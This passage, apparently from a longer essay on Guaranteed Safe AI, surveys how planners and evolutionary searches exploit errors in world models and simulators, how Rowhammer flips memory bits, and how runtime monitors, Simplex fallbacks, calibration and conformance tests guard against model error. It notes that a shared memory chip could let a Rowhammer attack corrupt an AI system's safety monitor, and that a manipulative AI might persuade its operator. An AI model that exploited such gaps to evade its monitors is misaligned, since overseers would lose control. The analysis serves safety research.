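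Optimisation can also push a system out of the model's domain of validity. The water tank's coarse model is accurate only while the stirrer runs. In that model, the stirrer uses electricity but does not affect the average temperature, so a planner told to save electricity would switch it off.

The error bound therefore has to hold for every state the planner can reach and every action it can take there, not just on average. Such a bound still holds for whichever plan the planner selects. If no prediction is off by more than 1 degree, the prediction for the selected plan isn't either, however many plans the planner compared.

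*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true in reality. For systems with finitely many states and actions, it proves that practically every imperfect model is exploitable if the agent can adjust its policy continuously. Many of these reversals are too small to matter. To rule out large ones, the paper uses Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma, which requires a limit on the total variation distance between the model and reality for every state and action. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, and we want to exclude reversals in which one policy scores more than 1 higher than another in the model but more than 1 lower in reality. If the distance is at most one in ten thousand, the agent can safely plan about 100 steps ahead. If it is one in a hundred, the limit is 11 steps.

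### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often planners exploit errors in learned world models. The models predict what a camera will see after a series of actions, in the compressed form that an image-recognition network produces. In one task, Wall, a simulated agent has to go through a door between two rooms to reach a position shown in a picture. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the best predictions, sampled 300 more like those, and so on for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in the simulator to see whether it worked.

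The planner's success rate on the 148 problems peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds of search. It fell to 39 per cent after 30 rounds and to 28 per cent when the search ran for 60, even though the predicted results kept improving throughout. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 64 of the 122 problems that the planner had solved at some point. At round 10, about 85 per cent of a predicted difference between two candidate plans was real, but by round 20 only 44 per cent was.

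Tian and colleagues traced these failures to the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions changed by only one. The trained model therefore underestimated how far an action moves the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. The usual accuracy test on held-out data did not detect the error. Further training on corrected positions raised the success rate to 82 per cent.

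In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that the planner had already solved. In the other six, that share was at most 8 per cent. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little sign of this effect on one task, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. Replanning also helped on Wall, where the planner solved 88 per cent of the problems when it stopped each search after ten rounds and could make a second plan. But replanning doesn't help if the first plan has already caused an accident.

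The same thing happens in layered models. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a learned model with three layers, in which the upper layers set intermediate goals and the lowest chooses the movements of a simulated robot in a maze. Over 90 steps of search, the gap between predicted and actual error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7, while the actual error hardly improved after the tenth step. The model picked the best of eight optimised plans only 12 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 27 per cent for eight recorded action sequences.

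Liu and colleagues also looked at mazes that the robot solved on only some attempts. In the failed attempts, 2.3 per cent of the top layer's goals were inside walls, compared with 0.9 per cent in the successful ones. An upper layer that represents walls slightly wrongly can thus give the layer below a goal it can't reach.

### Exploited physics engines

Optimisers exploited simulators long before anyone trained world models on images. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 stories from researchers whose programs imitate evolution. These programs randomly change many designs, keep those that score best in a simulation, and repeat the process.

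When Karl Sims evolved virtual swimming creatures in 1994, some reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. His simulator used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each time step. For a weight bouncing on a spring, this method adds energy at every step. With 600 steps per bounce, the energy grows by about 7 per cent per bounce, but with 12 steps it grows 18-fold. The error was small for typical movements, but the search favoured creatures whose movements made it large.

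Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with very few cells, which sank into the ground between steps and drifted along on the force the simulator used to push them out. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved brakes for aircraft landing on a ship and quickly got nearly perfect scores, because the winning designs produced forces too large for the computer to store, which it recorded as zero.

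William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-tested model of the forces between them. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search produced an arrangement that broke a different law of physics. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions, so the collection doesn't show how often such things happen. But the carbon case illustrates that repairing a model one fault at a time removes only the faults that a search has already found. The same problem occurs in learned models. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a model predicted that a robot arm would pick up a cube even when its grip had missed. Retraining the models on the planner's failures raised the success rate from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent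 in the most improved case, but the paper doesn't establish when the problem will return.

### Rowhammer

A proof about a computer program normally treats memory as a table of bits that change only when something writes to them. In the layer below, the main memory of nearly all computers is DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. In an effect called Rowhammer, repeatedly accessing one row of cells makes charge leak faster from the rows beside it, which can flip bits there.

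*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that ordinary memory had this fault. According to *RowHammer* (2016), a later summary of the work, they found it in 110 of 129 modules (85 per cent) made between 2008 and 2014, including every module from 2012 and 2013. As manufacturers make memory cells smaller, keeping them from disturbing one another becomes harder.

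The fault broke memory isolation, the rule that using one address never changes the data at another. Operating systems rely on this rule to keep programs apart. A proof that a system keeps them apart would still be correct about the table of bits, but it wouldn't apply to the chip. A model of a program can be exact, as described in the first section, only while the hardware keeps the bits stable. Ordinary programs rarely flip bits this way, so tests on typical software would suggest that the bit layer has almost no error. The error becomes large when someone chooses memory accesses to cause it.

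Newer memory is more resistant to Rowhammer but not immune. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, found that the defences built into DDR5, the current generation, have far fewer gaps than those in DDR4. They still bypassed the DDR5 defences on 15 SK Hynix devices, according to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*. GCVE's public vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-6202* (2025) lists the company's DDR5 modules made from 2021 to 2024 as affected. The latest DDR5 specification adds a count of how often each row is used, so that the chip can signal when it needs time to protect the neighbouring rows. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) warns that the security of this scheme depends heavily on how manufacturers implement it.

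Graphics cards are also vulnerable to Rowhammer. Nvidia had spent a year recommending error-correcting memory as the defence (Amir, 2026, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*), but in August 2026 The Hacker News reported an attack that worked despite it (*New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). Defences also slow memory down. In October 2026 AMD accepted slower DDR5 to guard against Rowhammer, although Antipov (2026) notes in *Безопасность за чужой счёт* that there had been no real incidents so far.

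In 2024 an advocate of provably safe hardware suggested a more complete solution. Engineers would model the physics of the memory chip, work out every harmful access pattern, and automatically translate programs into versions that never produce one. This would restore a sound link between the layers, but it needs a physical model with a proven error bound. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (Mutlu, 2026) found that existing physical models didn't explain all the main measurements on real chips. The paper's new simulations match the observed behaviour much better, but that doesn't rule out a harmful pattern that nobody has tried.

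### What do the remedies cost?

One remedy is to lower a plan's score wherever the model's predictions are uncertain. Engineers often train several models and measure uncertainty by how much they disagree. On Wall, this raised the success rate from 39 to 61 per cent, but it required training four more models. Models trained on the same faulty data can also all make the same mistake, which this method would not detect because they would agree.

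Avoiding uncertainty also doesn't always mean avoiding danger. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Zhaohui Wang (2026) simulated a robot driving among obstacles it could only partly observe. The robot crashed in 26 per cent of 200 runs without a penalty on uncertainty, and in 34 per cent with a strong one. The penalty steered it towards places where its movements were easy to predict, which in narrow corridors were often close to obstacles. Sixteen extra crashes are only moderate evidence that the penalty does harm, but it clearly didn't make the robot safer. A penalty on getting close to obstacles cut crashes to 1 per cent. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better when the robot can observe everything and its surroundings change smoothly.

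MOReL, a method from 2020, goes further and treats every highly uncertain step as a dead end. The proof of its guarantee about the resulting policy assumes that the method detects every step where the model is badly wrong, which is the hard part to establish for a safety claim.

Worst-case planning gives a stronger guarantee. The planner scores each plan by its result under the least favourable model in a set, as in the calculations with interval models. If the real system behaves like some model in the set, the real result is at least as good as the score, however many plans the planner searches.

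A guarantee that must hold for every model in a set requires more caution as the set grows to include worse conditions. Suppose a car must always be able to stop within 50 metres. If its brakes are sure to slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it can drive at 102 km/h. If the set includes a wet road that halves the braking, the limit is 72 km/h, and if it includes ice that allows only 1 metre per second every second, the limit is 36 km/h. The guarantee still rests on the unproved assumption that the set includes the conditions the car will actually meet, so if the engineer leaves out ice, it doesn't cover an icy road.

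A third approach keeps the planner close to what people have tested. Tian and colleagues limited every action to the range in the training data. Success on Wall rose from 39 to 52 per cent, but it fell from 77 to 70 per cent in another two-room task and from 64 to 61 per cent in a task with a robot arm and a cube. In the robot arm task, the final plan still failed on 16 per cent of the problems already solved. Those failures came from combinations of ordinary actions that the model mispredicted.

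A small network that infers actions from the predicted images gave better results. The planner penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. Success on Wall rose to 76 per cent, with at most 3 per cent more planning time. However, in one combination where the planner was already reliable, success fell from 67 to 52 per cent. The check has no proven bound either.

Liu and colleagues restricted the planner more tightly by training a network on recorded movements to propose 100 plans and using the world model only to choose among them. This lowered the actual error to 20.2, from 22.8 at the best point of the unrestricted search.

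Choosing from a short list also allows a simple guarantee. Suppose tests establish that a randomly proposed plan causes an accident with probability at most *p*. If the planner picks one of *N* independent proposals, the probability of an accident is at most *N* × *p*, however wrong the world model is. To keep that probability to one in ten thousand with 100 proposals, *p* must be at most one in a million. Establishing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million accident-free tests. With a million proposals, it would take about 30 billion tests. The guarantee requires conditions in use to match those in the tests, and an agent that keeps acting on its chosen plans may gradually change the conditions it operates in.

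## Can margins and checks during operation replace a proven bound?

When nobody can prove a bound on a model's error, engineers compare the model with measurements while the system runs, calibrate its predictions on past data, plan for a set of possibilities, or build in more strength than the model predicts is necessary. None of these methods requires a full theory of the error, but each depends on its own conditions.

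### Checking the model while the system runs

A safety proof about a model applies to a real machine as long as the machine behaves in ways the model allows. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to check this during operation. The method derives conditions on the machine's measurements and commands from a verified model, and the proof covers the real run while those conditions hold.

Their running example is a tank that must not overflow. Suppose it holds 100 litres, contains 95, and has a controller that resets the inflow at least every 10 seconds. An inflow of 0.5 litres per second can't overfill it before the controller's next turn. A controller that always leaves room for 10 seconds of inflow is therefore safe in the model. ModelPlex turns this proof into three checks:

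- The controller monitor tests each command before it reaches the valves. At 95 litres, it blocks any inflow above 0.5 litres per second, so the controller itself can be software that nobody has verified.
- The model monitor compares successive measurements. After 10 seconds at 0.4 litres per second, 95 litres should have become 99. If the sensor reads 99.3 and its own error is smaller than that gap, water is coming from somewhere the model leaves out.
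- The prediction monitor allows for a stated error in the physics until the next check. If up to 0.05 litres per second could leak in unnoticed, it lowers the permitted inflow to 0.45.

When a check fails, a fallback controller takes over and drains the tank. A check for a level above 100 litres would be simpler, but it would fail only after the tank had overflowed.

The checks need little computation during operation because a theorem prover has already shown that if the measurements satisfy the check, the model could have produced them. The computer only has to put numbers into inequalities. Generating the controller checks took between 0.3 and 23 seconds for models of the tank, two driver-assistance systems and a ground robot. In a simulated run with a check every 2 seconds, the controller monitor blocked an excessive inflow at 4 seconds. An unexpected extra inflow began at 12 seconds,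 and the model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, early enough for the fallback to prevent an overflow.

The main advantage of checking a layered world model during operation is that the check compares the coarse layer directly with the world, so it needs no error bound for each layer underneath. It can also reveal missing physics that nobody thought to list. On the first shuttle flight, for example, the position of the body flap showed that the aerodynamic model was wrong years before anyone could explain why.

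Checks during operation don't remove the need for a bound. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible if the real system can depart from the model without limit, because anything could happen between two measurements. If a burst pipe adds 0.6 litres per second to the permitted 0.45, the tank gains 10.5 litres in 10 seconds and overflows before the next check.

The bound becomes much easier to obtain because it only has to hold until the fallback has control. In the earlier expanding system, the error bound is 138 after 100 steps but only 0.0021 after two.

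### Can the fallback act in time?

This arrangement is a version of the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as a high-performance controller without guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers normally design a new switching rule for each system. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex instead derives the rule from a proof and also checks the physics.

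The architecture appeals to AI developers because the safety argument depends only on the monitor and the fallback, so in principle a company could retrain its AI model every week without redoing it. However, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions that make this possible.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the agenda, uses a variant called black-box Simplex to answer the complaint that guarantees would cover only short periods. The verifier only has to prove that after the next step or two, the backup controller could still bring the system to safety, not that the AI system's plan is safe forever. If it can't, the backup takes over at once.

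The longer the backup needs to make the system safe, the earlier it must take over. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 56 metres to stop. If the monitor runs ten times a second and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car may cover another 9 metres first. The monitor therefore has to trigger the brakes while at least 65 metres of road are still clear. In fog that limits the sensors to 50 metres, the guarantee holds only below 26 metres per second.

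These calculations depend on how accurately the model describes the car. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a Simplex system that stayed safe in simulation. On the physical vehicle, the researchers had to add safety margins by changing how far ahead the system predicted, because the model left out some effects.

The monitor can also fail together with the system it monitors. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists shared sensors, power supplies, processors and memory among the dependencies a safety case must examine. If the AI system and its monitor share a memory chip, a Rowhammer attack might corrupt the monitor. The monitor can also miss dangers that its sensors don't measure. For example, a thermometer at the bottom of a tank gives no warning of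 scalding water at the top. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to cases where the sensors don't show the whole state, but no check can detect a change that leaves every measurement the same.

Sometimes there is no adequate fallback. Sleipner A's pumps, for instance, couldn't keep up with the leak. No one can recall a virus after its release or a secret after an AI system has published it. A monitor can block such actions beforehand, but it has to rely on the model's prediction of their effects, with no chance to correct a mistake.

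### Calibrating a horizon on past data

Split conformal prediction can turn many recorded runs of a system into a statistical guarantee. Suppose an engineer sets aside 99 runs that were not used to build the model. For each run, she divides the actual error by the error the model predicted, then sorts the 99 ratios. If the 90th smallest is 1.4, she multiplies all future error predictions by 1.4.

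In a new run, the actual error then exceeds the enlarged prediction with a probability of at most 10 per cent, because the new run's ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99, and only ten of those places are above the 90th. The argument works for any model and any distribution of errors, although a poor model gets a large multiplier. The only assumption is exchangeability, which here means that the new run comes from the same conditions as the old ones, so any of the 100 could equally well have been the new one.

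In *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, Hongbo Wang (2026) used this method to certify how many steps ahead a learned world model can predict. Wang used the formula for accumulated error from the second section, but with a measured median error and growth rate, neither of which is an upper bound. Calibration was meant to shorten the resulting horizon if it was too long. The correction factor came out as 1 because the uncorrected horizons were already cautious enough.

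In 50 tests, the certified horizon was never longer than the measured one. The median ratio of certified to measured horizon was 0.67, so a model that stayed accurate for six steps would typically get a certificate for four. The certificates are therefore cautious but not useless, although every horizon was between one and eight steps.

After fifty tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A better calculation cannot extract much more from so little data. To get a finite multiplier with at most a one in ten thousand chance of failure, the engineer needs at least 9,999 calibration runs. For a one in a billion chance, she needs almost a billion runs, which brings back the problem of testing for very rare failures.

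Wang also tested the method with calibration data that didn't match the test conditions, calibrating models of a simulated robot's surroundings on scenes facing one way and testing them on rotated scenes. The target was for at most 10 per cent of horizons to be too long. With one ordinary network, 40 per cent were too long, and 11 per cent still were after calibration on four orientations. Another ordinary network gave no horizons that were too long, but its horizons were less useful. Three networks with the rotational symmetry built in gave none that were too long after calibration on a single orientation.

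A planner creates the same difficulty, because the plans it selects differ from randomly recorded runs. The engineer can calibrate on the plans it selects, but she has to recalibrate whenever the planner or its task changes. Across ten models, Wang found no relationship between the certified horizon and how far ahead a planner should look, though the test was too small to rule one out. He had hoped to find one, and results from his first trained model had suggested it.

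### Allowing for every possibility

No record covers everything that people might do. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a world model that includes people should give a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier should check the specification against all of them. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. A set avoids this problem because it can be correct without being precise.

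The difficulty is choosing its size. For example, suppose a self-driving car passes people on a pavement, reacts in half a second and brakes as hard as the car in the last example. The table gives the highest speed at which it can always stop in time.

| What the model allows a pedestrian to do | Highest provably safe speed |
|---|---|
| Step out at least 20 metres ahead of the car | 52 km/h |
| Step out at least 10 metres ahead | 33 km/h |
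| Step out at least 1 metre ahead | 6 km/h |
| Step out at any distance | 0 km/h |

The assumptions in the last row describe what people can really do, and under them the car can't drive at all. If the model also lets other drivers swerve into a parked car, standing still fails too, unless the specification ignores harm that would have happened anyway. To get a usable answer, the modeller has to leave out some behaviour that is possible but unlikely, which requires a judgement about probability that the set was supposed to make unnecessary.

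A critic raised this problem in an online discussion of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. Suppose an AI system writes software, and the model can't distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown security flaw. A cautious model has to treat all code as possibly dangerous, so nobody could run any. On this view, caution is of little use until the model predicts well, and getting it to predict well takes most of the effort. The critic seems right about software in general, though a narrower specification can help. For example, a program with no network access can't send data over the network, whatever its code does.

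*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests guaranteeing that a virus can't infect people by checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. This wouldn't require simulating a human body. But the paper acknowledges that the rule would also block some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. The rule is sound only if the calculation never misses a pair that would let the virus in, and if viruses have no other way in.

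Even according to the same defence, the approach suits electricity grids and supply chains better than chatbots or problems that depend on what individuals do. One reader asked how anyone could construct a sound set of human reactions to a manipulative AI system. If the set allows for any message persuading the operator to do anything, no message would pass as safe.

### Safety factors and conformance tests

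Engineers often guard against unknown errors with a safety factor. If they expect a bridge to carry 100 tonnes, a factor of 2 means designing it for 200. The spare strength can make up for a faulty calculation, weak steel or an overloaded lorry without engineers having to predict which will occur.

It is hard to know how large the margin must be. The first shuttle's body flap had enough spare travel, but the margins on Sleipner A and the X-43A were too small, and the engineers could not have used any formula to work out beforehand which would be enough.

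Engineers choose safety factors largely from experience with similar structures, and that experience supports the factor for an ordinary bridge much better than for a new kind of machine. Even for bridges, much of the improvement in safety came from better theory. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

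An optimiser also tends to go right up to the edge of a margin. If told to stay at least 2 metres from a building, a planner that minimises flying time will pass at exactly 2 metres wherever that is quicker, while a human pilot will usually stay much further away. With such a planner, the margin has to cover all of the model's error.

Conformance tests check for that error directly by giving the model and the real system the same inputs and comparing their behaviour. Abbas, Hoxha and Fainekos (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat conformance as a distance between the two and use an optimiser to search for behaviour that makes this distance large, which is a tougher test than random trials. But even if the search finds no large distance, one may still exist.

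*Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) develops a probabilistic version that bounds how often the distance is large. If a modelled drone always stays at least 2 metres from obstacles, and the real drone stays within half a metre of the modelled one in 99 per cent of flights, the real drone stays at least 1.5 metres from obstacles in at least 99 per cent of flights.

An engineer can also widen the model to include the gap, rather than only measure it. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) starts with an ordinary model and lets its starting state, inputs and equations vary within small ranges. An algorithm then chooses the ranges so that the model's predictions cover every recorded run, while keeping those predictions as narrow as it can.

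Which proofs carry over depends on what "cover" means. Suppose an unknown push moves a pendulum either left or right, and the pendulum is still on that side at the next measurement. A model that allows "left or right" at each measurement covers both cases, which is enough to prove that the pendulum never swings beyond a certain angle. But the model also allows left followed by right, which can't happen, so it isn't enough to prove that the pendulum stays on one side. That proof requires a model that covers whole sequences of measurements, not just each measurement separately. A still stricter standard requires the model to reproduce the system's internal states too, which the engineer then has to measure.

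For layered models, it matters whether such tests of the parts also cover the whole. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the model of each part meets the weakest standard, which considers each measurement separately, the combined model also meets it when engineers connect the parts in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. The paper demonstrates the method on a test bench for car brakes. If a machine has ten parts and each comes in three versions, engineers can examine 30 parts instead of 59,049 complete machines.

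The parts' chances of failure add up, as with the contracts described earlier, so the statistical guarantee for the whole machine is weaker than for any one part. The guarantee also assumes, as conformal prediction does, that future runs resemble the recorded ones. Where the recorded runs vary widely, the model's ranges may be too wide to rule out anything dangerous.

### Does a world model only move the problem?

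Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing tool, thinks this effort would be better spent on threat modelling, which means listing what people are worried about and asking why each thing would or wouldn't go wrong. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Instead of showing that the AI system is safe, someone has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough, which may be just as hard. He still wants formal verification used alongside other methods, but he thinks its advocates claim too much.

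Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, and that a world model makes them explicit. This applies to threat modelling too. A team that judges a danger unlikely relies on assumptions about the world, and nobody can check those for mistakes unless the team writes them down.

This is a good reply for a model made of equations that people can read. It is weaker for the learned models that would probably be needed for complicated environments, because their assumptions aren't explicit in the trained parameters. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that such models predict well but often leave operating assumptions and limits on uncertainty outside the model.

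Writing an assumption down also doesn't make it true, so the dispute depends on whether anyone can test it. Of the four substitutes, checks during operation provide the most direct test. A safety factor allows for wrong assumptions without identifying them, and a set of possibilities makes an assumption explicit without testing it. Calibration and conformance tests test the model only against past runs. A check like ModelPlex's tests it against the current run, while there may still be time to act.

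The defence of the agenda also relies on such checks. It mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation where three extra springs represented the bat's soft rubber. Nobody has certified the error of that approximation, but a monitor could detect when the real ball deviates from the simulated one and switch to a backup.

In a comment on the defence, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be "entirely pointless" if people really had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but ModelPlex's proof shows only that the tank won't overflow if it behaves as the model describes, and the monitor checks whether it does. He is still right about how people advertise such proofs, because without the monitor the proof is a guarantee only about the model.

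Threat modelling remains necessary either way. The tank's monitors measure its level and inflow because somebody worried about an overflow, and they would not detect poison in the water. Hatfield-Dodds's objection still mostly holds for sudden or irreversible harm, because by the time a measurement contradicts the model, it is too late for a fallback to help.
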